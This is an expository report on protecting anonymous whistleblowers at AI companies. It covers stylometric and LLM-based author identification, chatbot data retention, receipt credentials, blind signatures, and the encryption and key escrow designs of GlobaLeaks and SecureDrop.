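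Small models are poor at identifying a text's author without samples of the candidates' writing. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models by giving them a text and a list of meaningless author labels. The best model's accuracy fell from 43% with three candidates to 8% with fifteen, barely better than guessing. Adding a writing sample or style description for each author improved the results.

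A manager is therefore unlikely to pick the evaluator out of 400 colleagues by style alone, but style could help in choosing among the last three. Choosing among three people takes 1.6 bits of information. Style supplied about a quarter of that on average in Wang and Luo's experiment, though a stronger model with years of messages might do better. Evidence from style would not justify disciplining anyone, because a colleague can fake it. Desai and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users who were very familiar to the model and whom it had already identified from real comments. For 45% of those users, the model then attributed at least one of two imitations to the person imitated.

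### Making a report harder to attribute

Separate short fields for the rule, the breach, the model and the location of the evidence give the reporter less room for a personal writing style than one large text box, and make it easier to omit details. An investigator would naturally ask "How do you know?", but the answer often reveals the reporter's role, so a field for it should be optional.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) argues that text without explicit identifiers can still contain subtler details that identify people. Besides leaving out names, the evaluator should remove job titles, exact dates and phrases such as "as I said in March", unless the recipient needs them to find the evidence.

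Waiting before submitting a report weakens the link between opening a file and reporting its contents. If five people opened the file in the week before the report but 25 opened it over three months, waiting three months could make the set of possible authors five times larger, adding 2.3 bits of uncertainty about who wrote the report. This helps only if any of the 25 could have made the allegation. Waiting is also a bad idea when the concern is about a launch only a week away.

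The evaluator can talk to an intermediary, such as a lawyer, who then writes the report in their own words. This removes the evaluator's writing style, and an experienced intermediary may notice a revealing detail that the evaluator missed. But the intermediary may misunderstand a technical point, and usually learns who the evaluator is. The evaluator is then no longer anonymous to the intermediary and must rely on them to keep their identity confidential.

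A language model can also do the rewriting, with mixed results. Desai and colleagues asked Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the author's style without changing the meaning. For one set of confidential reviews, two models' accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. In Wang and Luo's experiment, heavy paraphrasing cut the information in the style from 0.43 bits to 0.17 but barely changed the information in the content, from 1.12 to 1.09. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting had a negligible effect on their method. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, propose having a model explain which features point to the author and then use the explanation to guide the rewriting.

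Rewriting can hide the evaluator's writing style, but the report will still show that the evaluator was at the meeting. Rewriting can also change the allegation. For example, a model might turn the observation "I found no results in the folder" into the claim "the company did not run the test", which could be false. The evaluator has to check every sentence against the original.

### Chatbots keep records

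A whistleblower who asks a chatbot for advice, or to rewrite a report, usually gives its provider the whole story. Halgand-Mishra (2026), in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, tells whistleblowers to share nothing sensitive with these services. She runs The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and reports that several recently came to it on ChatGPT's recommendation. She cites a Stanford study that found six large American companies all use chats to train their models by default. She also notes that a federal court ordered OpenAI to produce user logs in a copyright case. An employer suing a whistleblower could request similar logs, and attorney-client privilege might not cover them even if the whistleblower had shown the conversation to a lawyer.

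An OpenAI evaluator who drafts a report in ChatGPT, or an Anthropic evaluator who drafts one in Claude, normally sends the draft to the company that the report is about, even when using a personal account on a home computer. When OpenAI employees use its products as ordinary customers, the company's general privacy policy applies instead of its 2023 staff privacy policy. Even if the general policy restricts who may read customers' chats, the evaluator cannot check whether anyone at the company has read the draft.

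A service that forwards prompts without the user's name or IP address gives limited protection. Pham and colleagues tested this arrangement, and the provider could still compare an anonymous prompt with the evaluator's earlier conversations. A model running entirely on the evaluator's own computer sends nothing to a provider. It can rewrite a report, but it may be a poor test of whether the result is anonymous, because a stronger model may easily identify the author of a draft that the local model cannot attribute. On the conference reviews, the one open-weight model that Desai and colleagues tested identified 5% of the authors, compared with 55% for Fable 5.2.

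### Choosing which details to include

If a report contains only the statement "safety testing was inadequate", any of the 400 people who worked on the model could have written it, but the recipient has nothing to check. Pointing to the discrepancy between the checklist and the empty folder narrows the possible authors to 60, which reveals about 2.7 bits of identifying information. That disclosure is worthwhile because the recipient can confirm the discrepancy within minutes.

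Including the launch lead's remark would add as much again to the risk of identifying the evaluator. The remark could be important because it suggests that someone misled the meeting rather than just misfiling the results. The objection matters for the same reason, since it shows that the launch lead had been warned. But the recipient may be able to find both in the minutes or by interviewing the people who attended, even if the report mentions neither. So the evaluator should give priority to information the recipient could not easily discover alone.

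A two-way anonymous channel lets the evaluator do this in stages. The evaluator can begin with the checklist and folder, see whether the recipient investigates seriously, and mention the meeting only if the investigation stalls. But answering yes to a follow-up question such as "Were you at the launch meeting?" cuts the number of possible authors from sixty to nine. Refusing to answer can also be revealing if only people with something to hide refuse. Gadens, an Australian law firm, advises that whistleblowing policies should tell reporters they can refuse any question they think could reveal their identity. Recipients can make refusals less informative by repeating this with each question.

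### What the form and the investigators can do

A warning helps most before the reporter starts typing. It could ask them to consider the following:

- Have you raised this before, in a meeting, a message or a conversation with your manager?
- How many people know each fact or have opened each document you mention?
- Could you give a document's location instead of quoting or attaching it?
- Have you mentioned your role, an exact date or a remark that few people heard?
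- Are you drafting this in a chatbot that your employer provides or operates?

The form should not record the answers, which would themselves help to identify the reporter.

Investigators can protect the evaluator by starting with documents. If they audit the checklists for the last five launches, they will find the missing test without revealing that anyone reported it. If they also need interviews, they can ask the same questions of all nine people from the meeting and others who worked on the launch. Interviewing only the three objectors would show the whole team whom they suspect of making the report. Wider interviews take longer and give anyone who wants to hide evidence more warning, so investigators should secure the records first.

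Investigators should describe the allegation in their own words and not circulate the report, because its wording and details could identify the evaluator to someone who knows the team. Mallesons' *ASIC gives guidance on whistleblower policies*, a law firm's summary of guidance from Australia's corporate regulator, recommends that policies give practical examples of how a company protects a reporter's identity, such as redacting personal information. Investigators may need to know who marked the test as complete, but they can request the checklist's editing history without requesting access logs that show who opened the results folder, since those logs could also identify the evaluator.

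None of these measures protects the reporter if only one person could have known the fact. In that case, the recipient should warn the reporter through the channel before doing anything that would reveal the fact to others, and ask whether the problem can be proved another way.

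## Credentials for returning to a report and for proving employment

The evaluator's report gives the locations of the launch checklist and the empty results folder. A recipient finds a second folder with a similar name and needs to ask whether the evaluator checked it too. Investigators usually phone or email a named reporter. JD Supra's *Improving the Investigation of Anonymously Reported Concerns* therefore treats exchanging messages through the hotline as essential for anonymous reports. The University of Michigan, which runs such a hotline, warns that an investigation may suffer if the reporter does not answer questions.

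The evaluator also needs answers. EthicsPoint's *Follow Up*, a help page on the reporting portal that NAVEX sells, says reporters can ask questions and see whether investigators found the allegation at least partly correct. California's SB 53 requires monthly updates, but an anonymous reporter has to return to the report to read them.

An ordinary account would make it easy to return to a report, but opening one usually requires an email address or a staff login. A receipt shows only that its holder submitted the report or got the receipt from someone who did. The server doesn't need a name, and if the evaluator files a second report under a new receipt, the receipts themselves don't link the two reports.

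### From issue to expiry

When the evaluator submits a report through GlobaLeaks, the server generates a random 16-digit receipt. The evaluator stores this number and enters it on a later visit to read and answer any messages. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the server also uses the receipt to lock the evaluator's encryption key, so it needs the receipt again to open the conversation. The receipt expires under the site's data retention policy.

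SecureDrop issues its receipt before the source sends anything. SecureDrop's *How To Submit* shows a screen with a "codename", a phrase of random words that the source needs to log back in. "Passphrase" would be a clearer term, and in *Journalist/Source Codename ambiguity is potentially confusing*, a discussion on GitHub, a contributor asks why SecureDrop uses "codename" when seven words hardly resemble a name.

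Commercial hotlines often use a two-part credential. EthicsPoint issues a report key, and the reporter chooses a password. EthicsPoint's *Report by Phone* gives callers the same pair and asks them to return online or by phone in two to three business days.

Austria's audit regulator, APAB, uses EQS Group's Integrity Line. According to APAB's *Whistleblower-Service*, the reporter receives a reference number as proof of submission and can then set up a secure mailbox with a username and password of their own choosing. A reporter who skips the mailbox still has the reference number but cannot receive questions. OpenAI's portal runs on the same product, although customers may configure it differently.

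| System | What the reporter needs to return | Who chooses the secret |
|---|---|---|
| GlobaLeaks | A 16-digit receipt | The server |
| SecureDrop | A codename of seven words | The server |
| EthicsPoint | A report key and a password | The reporter chooses the password |
| Integrity Line, as APAB uses it | A username and a password | The reporter chooses both |

People more easily remember passwords they choose themselves, but they also reuse them. An evaluator who picks the username they use on a programming forum makes the report easy to trace to them. Having the server generate the secret avoids this.

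The reporter is responsible for storing the secret. SecureDrop's *Passphrase Best Practices* recommends memorising it, keeping a paper copy only until it is memorised, and never storing it on a computer or phone. It also suggests logging in at least monthly to avoid forgetting it. GlobaLeaks makes the receipt resemble a phone number so that the reporter can hide it among other numbers, although the receipt is longer than the 15-digit maximum for international phone numbers.

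### How hard a receipt is to guess

GlobaLeaks' 16-digit receipts have 10<sup>16</sup> possible values, or about 53 bits. SecureDrop's seven-word codenames are much harder to guess. sts10 (2023), a blogger who analysed the word list, calculated 12.892 bits per word, which corresponds to about 7,600 equally likely words. Seven words therefore give about 90 bits, or roughly 150 billion times as many possibilities as a receipt. SecureDrop also puts spaces between the words, which prevents two different selections from producing the same phrase. Without spaces, this could happen if the list contained "neighbor", "hood" and "neighborhood".

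After repeated failed logins, GlobaLeaks makes anyone guessing receipts through the login page wait up to 60 seconds to complete each attempt. At one guess a minute, an attacker makes about 526,000 guesses a year. If the site has 100 active receipts, the chance of finding any of them in a year is about 5 in a billion. With 10,000 connections guessing at the same pace, the chance is about 1 in 19,000. GlobaLeaks also delays logins when an organisation's site exceeds ten in an hour, though another column of its documentation gives this limit as per minute.

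These delays matter far more when the secret is short. An attacker can try every four-digit PIN in a week at one guess a minute, but in less than two minutes at 100 guesses a second with no delay. A two-part credential is similarly weak if someone finds the report key on a piece of paper, because only the password is left to guess.

An intruder who has copied the server's database can skip the login page and test guesses on their own computers. Each guess must still go through key derivation, a deliberately slow calculation that turns the receipt into an encryption key. GlobaLeaks uses Argon2id for this, with settings that require 128 MB of memory and one second of computation. At that speed, one machine would take about 320 million years to try all 10<sup>16</sup> receipts and, on average, half that time to find a particular one.

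That figure assumes one machine making one guess at a time. A million machines making ten guesses a second each would need about 32 years to try every possibility. Few employers could mount such an attack, but 53 bits leaves much less margin than 90 against a government that keeps a stolen database and waits for faster hardware.

### One salt for every receipt

A salt is a random value that a server mixes into a password before hashing it. If every user has a different salt, an attacker has to repeat the slow hashing for each user they test a guess against. GlobaLeaks gives each staff account its own salt but uses a "per-system salt for whistleblowers".

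Receipts share a salt so that the server can check them quickly. A recipient types a username, which the server uses to look up that person's salt, but a reporter types only the receipt. If each report had its own salt, the server would have to try the receipt with each one in turn, which could take 100 seconds if there were 100 active reports. With a shared salt, it does the calculation once and looks for a match.

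An attacker with the database can also test each guess against all 100 receipts at once, which removes log<sub>2</sub>(100) ≈ 6.6 bits of protection and leaves about 46.5. The million machines would then find their first match after about four months on average. This only helps someone who would be happy to read any report, since a manager who wants one particular report would still need about 16 years on average to find its receipt.

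GlobaLeaks' documentation mentions the shared salt in connection with login but does not specify which salt the software uses to derive the encryption key. A separate salt for that key would make little difference, because an attacker who found the receipt by testing guesses against the stored login value could then derive the key with one more calculation.

The documentation is also unclear about how much computation each guess takes. In GlobaLeaks' description of its encryption, key derivation has stronger settings than the login check. If so, an attacker would target the login value, which takes less computation to test, and 3.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> machine-years is an overestimate. But its account of application security describes the login value as a hash of a key derived from the password, at 16 passes over 128 MB, which suggests that guessing is equally slow either way.

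GlobaLeaks relies on expiry to limit how many receipts are active at once. Adding two digits to each receipt would also cancel the advantage an attacker gets from 100 active receipts, but reporters would have a longer number to copy. Alternatively, the system could give the reporter a non-secret report number along with the secret. The server could use the number to find the right salt, as it does with a staff username. EthicsPoint's report key and password could work this way.

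### Lost and stolen receipts

If the evaluator forgets the receipt, there is nowhere to send a replacement. EthicsPoint's *Follow Up on a Previously Submitted Concern* tells people who lose the key or password to file a new report and mention the old one. IntegrityCounts, another hotline service, gives similar advice to reporters who choose its "strictly anonymous" option.

A reporter who loses access can restore contact by submitting a new report, but this doesn't prove that they wrote the first one. Suppose the evaluator's manager has heard about the investigation and writes: "I wrote to you about the missing test and lost my password. What have you found?" The recipient can't tell this apart from a genuine message. The recipient should ask for something that only the original reporter is likely to know, such as a question it asked through the channel and the answer it received, before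 continuing the old conversation under a new receipt. Until then, the recipient can investigate any new facts without revealing what was in the first report.

Anyone who steals a reporter's receipt can read the conversation and write to the recipient as the reporter. If a colleague finds the receipt in the reporter's desk, its location reveals who made the report. SecureDrop therefore tells sources to avoid any physical or digital connection between themselves and the passphrase. A screenshot on a work phone creates such a connection, as does a password saved in a browser that syncs with a company account.

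SecureDrop's *After You Submit* tells sources to delete each reply before leaving the page, so that someone who later learns the codename cannot read it. The evaluator has to remember anything they will need from the reply, because someone could find and read a written copy.

### Notifications and the timing of return visits

Reporters who leave no contact details also have to remember to check for replies. EthicsPoint's *Follow Up* page for another employer says a response may take up to ten business days and that anyone who has not given an email address should check periodically. IntegrityCounts tells strictly anonymous reporters to log in every 24 to 48 hours. Reporters who leave contact details get notifications and can reset their password.

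Notifications require a stored address. Even if the vendor hides it from the employer, the vendor's staff, an intruder or someone with a court order could connect it to the report. A colleague could also see a notification on the evaluator's locked phone. An address created only for this purpose, over Tor and without a recovery phone number, reduces the risk, but then the evaluator has to check another inbox and might as well check the portal. It is better for the recipient to say when the next message will arrive, for example by noon on the first Monday of the month.

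Each return visit also creates a new record. SecureDrop's *Using the Journalist Workstation* describes a checkmark that shows the journalist that the source has read and deleted a reply. In EthicsAlert, another reporting product, the recipient can hover over a checkmark to see when the reporter read the latest update, according to the manual *Accessing reports*.

The times when a reporter reads messages could help someone narrow down the suspects. Suppose 60 people could have written the report, and each time the reporter logs in, calendars and door records rule out half of the remaining innocent people because they were presenting, driving or on a plane. After five visits, only about two of the 59 innocent people would still be suspects. Real records are less conclusive, since people can read messages on a phone during a meeting. Still, a recipient rarely needs to know more than that the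 reporter has seen the message, so the software could show only the date, or nothing. The reporter should take the same precautions on every visit as for the original submission.

### How often reporters return

Most of the data on how often anonymous reporters return to their reports comes from companies that sell hotlines. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous, and the reporter returned at least once in 31% of those cases. The middle half of organisations had return rates between 19% and 42%. The median return rate was 26% in 2024 and peaked at 36% in 2019.

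About seven in ten anonymous reporters at a typical organisation never see the recipient's questions, based on NAVEX's figure. The figure doesn't separate reporters who lost their password from those who forgot to return or had nothing more to say, and it counts a single visit as a return even if the reporter didn't answer anything. JD Supra notes that the company's first message is often a generic assurance that it is looking into the matter. Reporters who return and find only that message may not check again.

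Investigators substantiated 34% of anonymous reports and 50% of named ones at the median organisation. Anonymous reports are therefore often right, but these figures exclude cases closed for "insufficient information". Suppose an organisation receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 20 because the reporters didn't answer its questions, and substantiates 27 of the other 80. Its rate under NAVEX's method is 34%, although it confirmed only 27% of the reports. Investigators probably close anonymous reports for this reason more often than named ones, and if so, the real gap is wider.

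However, part of the gap may come from what people report anonymously. Across NAVEX's data set, 40% of discrimination reports were anonymous, and investigators substantiated 32% of all discrimination reports. For data privacy, the figures were 8% and 74%. A privacy breach usually leaves records, whereas discrimination may depend on intent. The closest category to the evaluator's concern is probably product quality and safety, with 18% anonymous and 69% substantiated. A missing test should be easier to confirm than most anonymous allegations.

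It is unclear whether return visits help investigators. NAVEX links the higher return rate in 2025 to a slight rise in the share of anonymous reports that were substantiated, but that share rounds to 34% in both years. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, because reporters with good evidence may be more likely to come back.

Safecall, a competing hotline, has a similar share of anonymous reports, at 56% according to Law Debenture's *The Safecall 2026 Whistleblowing Benchmark Report* (2026). *ASIC's expectations for whistleblower programs* (Lyras, Bartlett and colleagues, 2026) summarises a survey of 134 companies by ASIC, Australia's corporate regulator. The companies received 8,095 disclosures in the year to June 2025 and substantiated 24% of the matters they investigated, far below NAVEX's overall median of 44%. The two figures may not be comparable, because 13 companies received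 about 74% of the Australian disclosures and could dominate the Australian rate if it is pooled, while NAVEX's median gives each organisation equal weight. Neither source covers AI companies separately.

### Proving employment with a blind signature

A receipt proves that someone is returning to their own report, but not that they work for the company. A recipient may want to know that an allegation comes from an employee rather than a competitor or a prankster. Requiring a company login would confirm this, but it would also identify the reporter.

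A blind signature is a digital signature on a message that the signer cannot read. *Data management for platform-mediated public services* (2019) compares it to signing an envelope. Anyone can later verify the signature, but the signer cannot tell who received it. If a company used ordinary signatures, it could record which employee received each one and look it up when a report arrived.

The method works with RSA, a common signature system. The company publishes two numbers, *n* = 33 and *e* = 3, and keeps a third, *d* = 7, secret. Every result is the remainder after division by 33. Raising a number to the public power 3 and then to the secret power 7 gives back the original number.

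1. The evaluator's device picks a token, 5, and a blinding factor, 2.
2. It calculates 5 × 2<sup>3</sup> = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7. The evaluator logs in under their own name and sends the company this blinded value.
3. The company checks that the evaluator is an employee who has not already collected a token. It signs by calculating 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543, which leaves 28, and returns the 28.
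4. The device removes the blinding factor by dividing 28 by 2, which gives the signature 14. This works because signing has turned the 2<sup>3</sup> back into 2.
5. Weeks later, the evaluator submits a report over Tor with the token 5 and the signature 14. The portal calculates 14<sup>3</sup> = 2,744, which leaves 5. This matches the token, so the portal accepts the report and marks the token as used.

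The company's records show that the evaluator sent the number 7. That doesn't link the evaluator to token 5, because other tokens could also have produced 7, such as token 2 with a blinding factor of 26. For every token that could be signed this way, some blinding factor gives 7, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal which token the evaluator had.

A real system would use an *n* hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 and work out the secret key. It would also sign a hash of the token instead of the token itself. Otherwise, an outsider could pick 14 as a signature, cube it modulo 33, and present the result, 5, as a valid token without contacting the company.

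### Existing tools that prove membership of a group

No deployed concern channel appears to use blind signatures to check employment. The closest working tool is StealthNote, a message board where people post as anonymous members of a company. Aztec, which develops privacy software, explains that Google signs a login token for the user's work account, and that the token contains a hash of the user's message. StealthNote then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the account belongs to the company without revealing the user's name or email address. *Today's Ring Signatures and Related Tools* notes that Aztec does the verification and hosts the site, so Aztec can still censor posts.

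Fischietto's *How It Works* describes a prototype that applies the same idea to whistleblowing. During sign-in, the prototype sends the identity provider a hash of the report, and the provider includes the hash in the signed token. If the provider logs the hash with the account name, anyone who later obtains both the log and the report can hash the report and find its author. A blind signature avoids this risk, as would mixing a secret random value into the hash. But an employer that manages its staff's Google accounts may still be able to see who signed in to an unusual outside service, and when.

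A ring signature proves that someone in a group signed a message without showing who. The signer creates it by combining their own private key with the other members' public keys. *Electronic Reporting Using SM2-Based Ring Signcryption* (Yu, Jie and Li, 2025) proposes a version for whistleblowing that can trace malicious reporters. Tracing might deter false reports, but it can also unmask an honest reporter whom someone has labelled malicious. The evaluator would therefore have confidentiality at best, rather than anonymity.

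### Limits of employment tokens

A blind signature hides the evaluator only among the people who have collected tokens. If 12 of a company's 3,000 employees have collected them, the report must have come from one of the 12 or someone they gave a token to. An employee who asked for a token the day before a report arrived would look suspicious even if the cryptography were sound. The company should therefore issue tokens to every employee automatically, perhaps once a quarter, long before most of them have anything to report.

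A dishonest company could also sign each employee's token with a different key, then identify the reporter by checking which key matches the report. Publishing a single key for all staff and having each device check its signature against it prevents this. *A Practical and Privacy-Preserving Framework for Real-World Large Language Model Services* (2024) describes partially blind signatures, which let the signer see an agreed part of the message, such as an expiry date. An expiry date set 90 days after each person's request could identify them, so it is safer to use one date for all staff, which reveals almost nothing.

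Employees can give tokens away, so a valid token proves only that an employee once collected it. The person using it might be a former colleague or a journalist. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) suggests that deterring people from sharing anonymous credentials seems to require some way of linking their uses. In a concern channel, linking would tell the recipient that the same person had written two reports, and the combined details could help identify that person. The paper also describes credentials that reveal their owner's identity if used too often. That rule would be unsuitable here because it could expose an evaluator who lost a receipt and tried to report again with the same token. Instead, the portal can reject a used token, and the company can issue each employee several.

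The evaluator also has to get the token off a work device without leaving a trace, and still needs Tor or a similar network to submit the report. This may not be worth the trouble for an internal channel, because an outsider is unlikely to know where the launch checklist is, and the recipient can open it to see whether the allegation is true. Proof of employment is more useful to a recipient outside the company, who can't open the checklist.

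## Encrypting messages and controlling who can read them

When the evaluator answers the recipient's question about the second folder, the answer passes through a server that belongs to the company or a vendor. Encryption makes the answer unreadable without a key, so it protects the evaluator only from people who can't get that key.

### Who holds the key

Encryption in transit, such as TLS, protects a message between the evaluator's browser and the portal, which decrypts it on arrival. With encryption at rest, the portal encrypts the message before writing it to disk, so someone who steals the disk can't read it without the key. With end-to-end encryption, only the evaluator's and the recipient's devices have the keys, so the server can't read the messages it passes on.

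A service can encrypt data in transit and at rest and still let its staff read everything. If the storage key is in the server's settings, anyone who controls the server can use it to decrypt the stored data. A vendor that promises "AES-256 encryption" has named a strong standard cipher but hasn't said who has the key.

### How GlobaLeaks locks a report

GlobaLeaks ties its storage keys to people's passwords and receipts. It uses key pairs: anyone can encrypt something with the public key, but decrypting it takes the private key. This lets the server encrypt a report for a recipient who is offline. GlobaLeaks describes the process in its encryption protocol:

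1. A recipient follows an activation link and chooses a password. The server generates a key pair for the recipient and stores the private key, encrypted with a secret derived from the password.
2. The evaluator submits a report. The server generates the receipt and a key pair for the evaluator, and encrypts the evaluator's private key with a secret derived from the receipt.
3. The server generates another key pair for this report alone. It encrypts the answers, attachments, comments and metadata with the public key.
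4. The server copies the report's private key for the evaluator and for each recipient, and encrypts each copy with that person's public key.

With three recipients, the server stores one encrypted report and four encrypted copies of its key, one for each recipient and one for the evaluator. When a recipient logs in, the password decrypts the recipient's private key, which decrypts the report's key, which decrypts the report. The evaluator uses the receipt to open the same report.

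Separate keys let the company control who can read each report. If the evaluator accuses the head of compliance, the server can leave that person out when it makes the copies. To add a recipient later, someone who already has access must log in, because the server needs the report's private key to make another copy.

The person granting access also has to pick the right colleague. Ongaro and Fiorillo (2026), in *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?*, used language models to help review the GlobaLeaks source code and confirmed 29 vulnerabilities. One was that the screen for granting access identified recipients only by a display name, which any recipient could change. A recipient could therefore pose as another and gain access to a report.

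GlobaLeaks builds the protocol from four standard algorithms:

| Algorithm | What it does |
|---|---|
| Argon2id | Turns a password or receipt into a key, slowly enough to make guessing expensive |
| Curve25519 | Lets a sender and the owner of a public key arrive at the same secret without sending it |
| XSalsa20 | Expands a secret into a long stream of random-looking bits and combines it with the message; the same stream restores the message |
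| Poly1305 | Adds a tag that stops matching if anyone alters the encrypted message |

Curve25519 uses points on a curve, including a fixed public point *G*. The recipient's private key is a number *a*, and the public key is the point *aG*. The sender picks a random number *b*, calculates *b*(*aG*) and sends *bG* along with the message. The recipient calculates *a*(*bG*), which is the same point, and both sides use it as their shared secret. An eavesdropper who has only *aG* and *bG* cannot feasibly calculate the secret. The software then discards *b*, so even the sender cannot decrypt the message later.

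### When the server can read a report

In GlobaLeaks, the server is the sender in this calculation. The evaluator's browser sends the report over TLS or Tor, and the server encrypts it on arrival. The server also decrypts the report whenever a recipient or the evaluator opens it or a recipient exports it. It therefore has the plaintext (the readable text) at each of these times.

Between requests, the GlobaLeaks server holds only encrypted data. According to GlobaLeaks, even while a recipient is logged in, the server stores their private key encrypted with a session key that only the browser keeps. The browser sends the session key with each request, and the server uses it to decrypt the private key for that request alone. Someone who copied the server's memory between requests should not find a usable key.

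GlobaLeaks moved password hashing from the server to the browser (*Changes in version 5.0.44*). This keeps the password off the server, which helps recipients who use the same password elsewhere. But the browser sends the hash to the server, which uses it to unlock the private key. In the version 5.0.94 code that Ongaro and Fiorillo print, the login function places that private key in a session on the server.

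In its threat model, GlobaLeaks describes communication as "encrypted end-to-end with the GlobaLeaks platform", which treats the server as one of the ends. The ends are usually understood to be the devices of the people communicating, so GlobaLeaks is not end-to-end encrypted in the usual sense. It encrypts stored data, which the server can decrypt only while a participant is using the site. This is much better than keeping the storage key in a settings file, but the evaluator still has to trust whoever runs the server.

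### Four ways to attack the design

A thief who copies the database gets only encrypted reports and encrypted keys, and has to guess a password or receipt to read the reports. The recipients' passwords are the more likely weak point, because people choose them and each one opens every report its owner can read. GlobaLeaks rejects passwords with fewer than 12 characters or without a mix of character types. When GlobaLeaks (2020) released version 4, it turned on automatic encryption of all submission data for new sites but left it optional for existing ones, so older sites may still hold unencrypted data and their operators should check the setting.

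An intruder who controls the running server can copy each new report as it arrives. To read older reports, the intruder must wait for a recipient to log in and then capture that recipient's private key, which opens everything the recipient can read. If recipients log in every morning, the encryption delays the intruder by about a day.

Ongaro and Fiorillo found an easier attack, which could give someone lasting access after a few minutes at a recipient's unlocked laptop. The server let a logged-in user set a new password without checking the old one, and re-encrypted the private key to match. They also found that a recipient whose account an administrator had disabled could regain access by resetting their password. On an encrypted site this also requires the recovery key, which a departing recipient may have printed. GlobaLeaks addressed the most critical findings before the review came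 out in July 2026, but the reviewers did not verify the fixes.

A malicious administrator who manages only the website's settings can't open stored reports unless key escrow is on, though they could presumably add an account of their own as a recipient of future reports. One who manages the underlying machine can change the software and do anything an intruder can. GlobaLeaks treats administrators as trusted, and Ongaro and Fiorillo excluded the abuse of legitimate administrative authority from their review because they consider it a matter of governance. This is the most serious gap for an employer-run channel, because the administrators may take orders from the people accused in a report.

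If the server's operator has no decryption key, a court order can only make it hand over encrypted data. This helps when a vendor or hosting company runs the server, because a litigant must then seek the report from the recipients or the AI company, who may object. It makes little difference when the AI company is the defendant, because a court can order it to produce whatever the recipients can read. In that case, the evaluator's protection comes from never having given a name.

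### Key escrow

Some recipients will forget their passwords, leave or die. GlobaLeaks gives each recipient a recovery key that works if they forget the password, but some will lose both. An administrator can prepare for this by turning on key escrow, which gives them an escrow key. The server then stores an extra copy of each private key that the escrow key can unlock. This lets the administrator reset a recipient's password without losing the reports, and give other administrators the same power.

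Suppose the chief technology officer approved the disputed launch and the portal's administrator works in that officer's department. With escrow on, the administrator could reset a recipient's password and read the evaluator's report. The recipient would probably notice when their password stopped working, but by then the administrator would have read the report. Escrow also weakens the defence against a court order, because the operator can decrypt everything, and it gives a thief more passwords to attack.

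GlobaLeaks recommends escrow to prevent data loss but advises against it if only recipients should have access to reports, which is what most employers promise for the channels they run. Having several recipients is a safer way to prevent data loss, since each has a separate copy of the report's key. If each of three recipients had a 5% chance of losing both password and recovery key in a year, and the losses were independent, the chance of all three losing access would be 0.05<sup>3</sup>, or 1 in 8,000. But each extra recipient could also leak the report, so three is probably better than ten.

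In GlobaLeaks, any administrator with the escrow key can use it alone. A company that still wants escrow could split the key between two people, such as the general counsel and an outside director. One gets a random string of bits as long as the key. The other gets the key with a bit flipped wherever the random string has a 1. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their half alone, but together they can restore it by flipping the same bits again.

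GlobaLeaks tells operators to document their decision about key escrow in the privacy policy. This matters a great deal for an employer-run channel because reporters can't inspect the server's settings. The policy should name the role that holds the escrow key, list the circumstances in which it may be used, and commit to telling affected reporters through the channel when it is used. If a company would be embarrassed to publish these details, it should leave escrow off.

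### SecureDrop's current design

In SecureDrop, too, the server encrypts each submission after it arrives. *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (Myers, 2025) explains that encrypting in the source's browser would require JavaScript, which SecureDrop tells sources to turn off. Myers, who works on SecureDrop at the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it, acknowledges that the system is not end-to-end encrypted.

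SecureDrop differs from GlobaLeaks mainly in that its server never has the private key for submissions. The server encrypts submissions with the newsroom's public key, using PGP, a long-established encryption standard. Journalists download the encrypted files and decrypt them on a computer that never connects to the internet, or on a newer workstation that uses software to isolate the files from the network.

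Suppose an intruder has access for a week to a server that holds 100 old reports and receives two new ones in that time. On GlobaLeaks, the intruder could read all 102, because recipients' keys pass through the server when they log in. On SecureDrop, the intruder could read the two new reports and anything still in memory, but the other old reports would stay encrypted no matter how often the journalists logged in.

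According to SecureDrop's threat model, submissions may stay in memory for up to 24 hours, and the server handles codenames and conversations in plaintext, so an intruder can read messages between a journalist and source as they write them. The threat model dates from version 0.3 but is still in the documentation. The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017) describes a vulnerability that could have let an attacker read documents in memory before the server encrypted them. The foundation considered an attack extremely unlikely but advised newsrooms with government-level adversaries to reinstall.

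An AI company could not simply copy this arrangement. SecureDrop requires newsrooms to keep the servers on their own premises, so that anyone with a court order has to take it to the newsroom. The design depends on the organisation wanting to protect its sources. At an AI company, the same rule would put a server that handles plaintext in a building run by the evaluator's employer. All journalist accounts also share one inbox, so a head of compliance with an account could download a complaint about themselves.

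### The new SecureDrop protocol

The foundation and researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, are developing a protocol that encrypts messages in the source's browser. Myers says a predecessor built a prototype using the protocol from the messaging app Signal. That protocol is a poor fit for Tor Browser because it requires each device to store keys and keep updating them. Tor Browser deletes everything when the source quits, so the source comes back with only the passphrase.

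The server could store those keys for the source in encrypted form. On a service with millions of users, one more encrypted record would reveal nothing, but a newsroom's SecureDrop may have one or two users a day, so a new record would show that someone had made contact. A new record on a company's concern channel would reveal the same thing.

The new protocol therefore has no accounts. A visitor downloads a fixed number of small encrypted clues, 500 in Myers's example, and the browser tries to decrypt each one. If a message is waiting for that visitor, one clue will decrypt and give the information needed to download it; otherwise none will. Because the number is fixed and the server makes new clues for every request, nobody can use repeated visits to count the messages or tell when one arrives.

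In *The SecureDrop Protocol*, Berra, Linker and colleagues (2026) analysed the design with Tamarin, a program that checks a protocol against an attacker who can intercept and forge messages. They also gave mathematical proofs of its security. The protocol combines conventional and quantum-resistant encryption, which protects sources against someone who copies the messages now to decrypt them later with a quantum computer. Curve25519, which GlobaLeaks uses, does not provide this protection. Tests showed the new protocol is fast enough to run in a browser.

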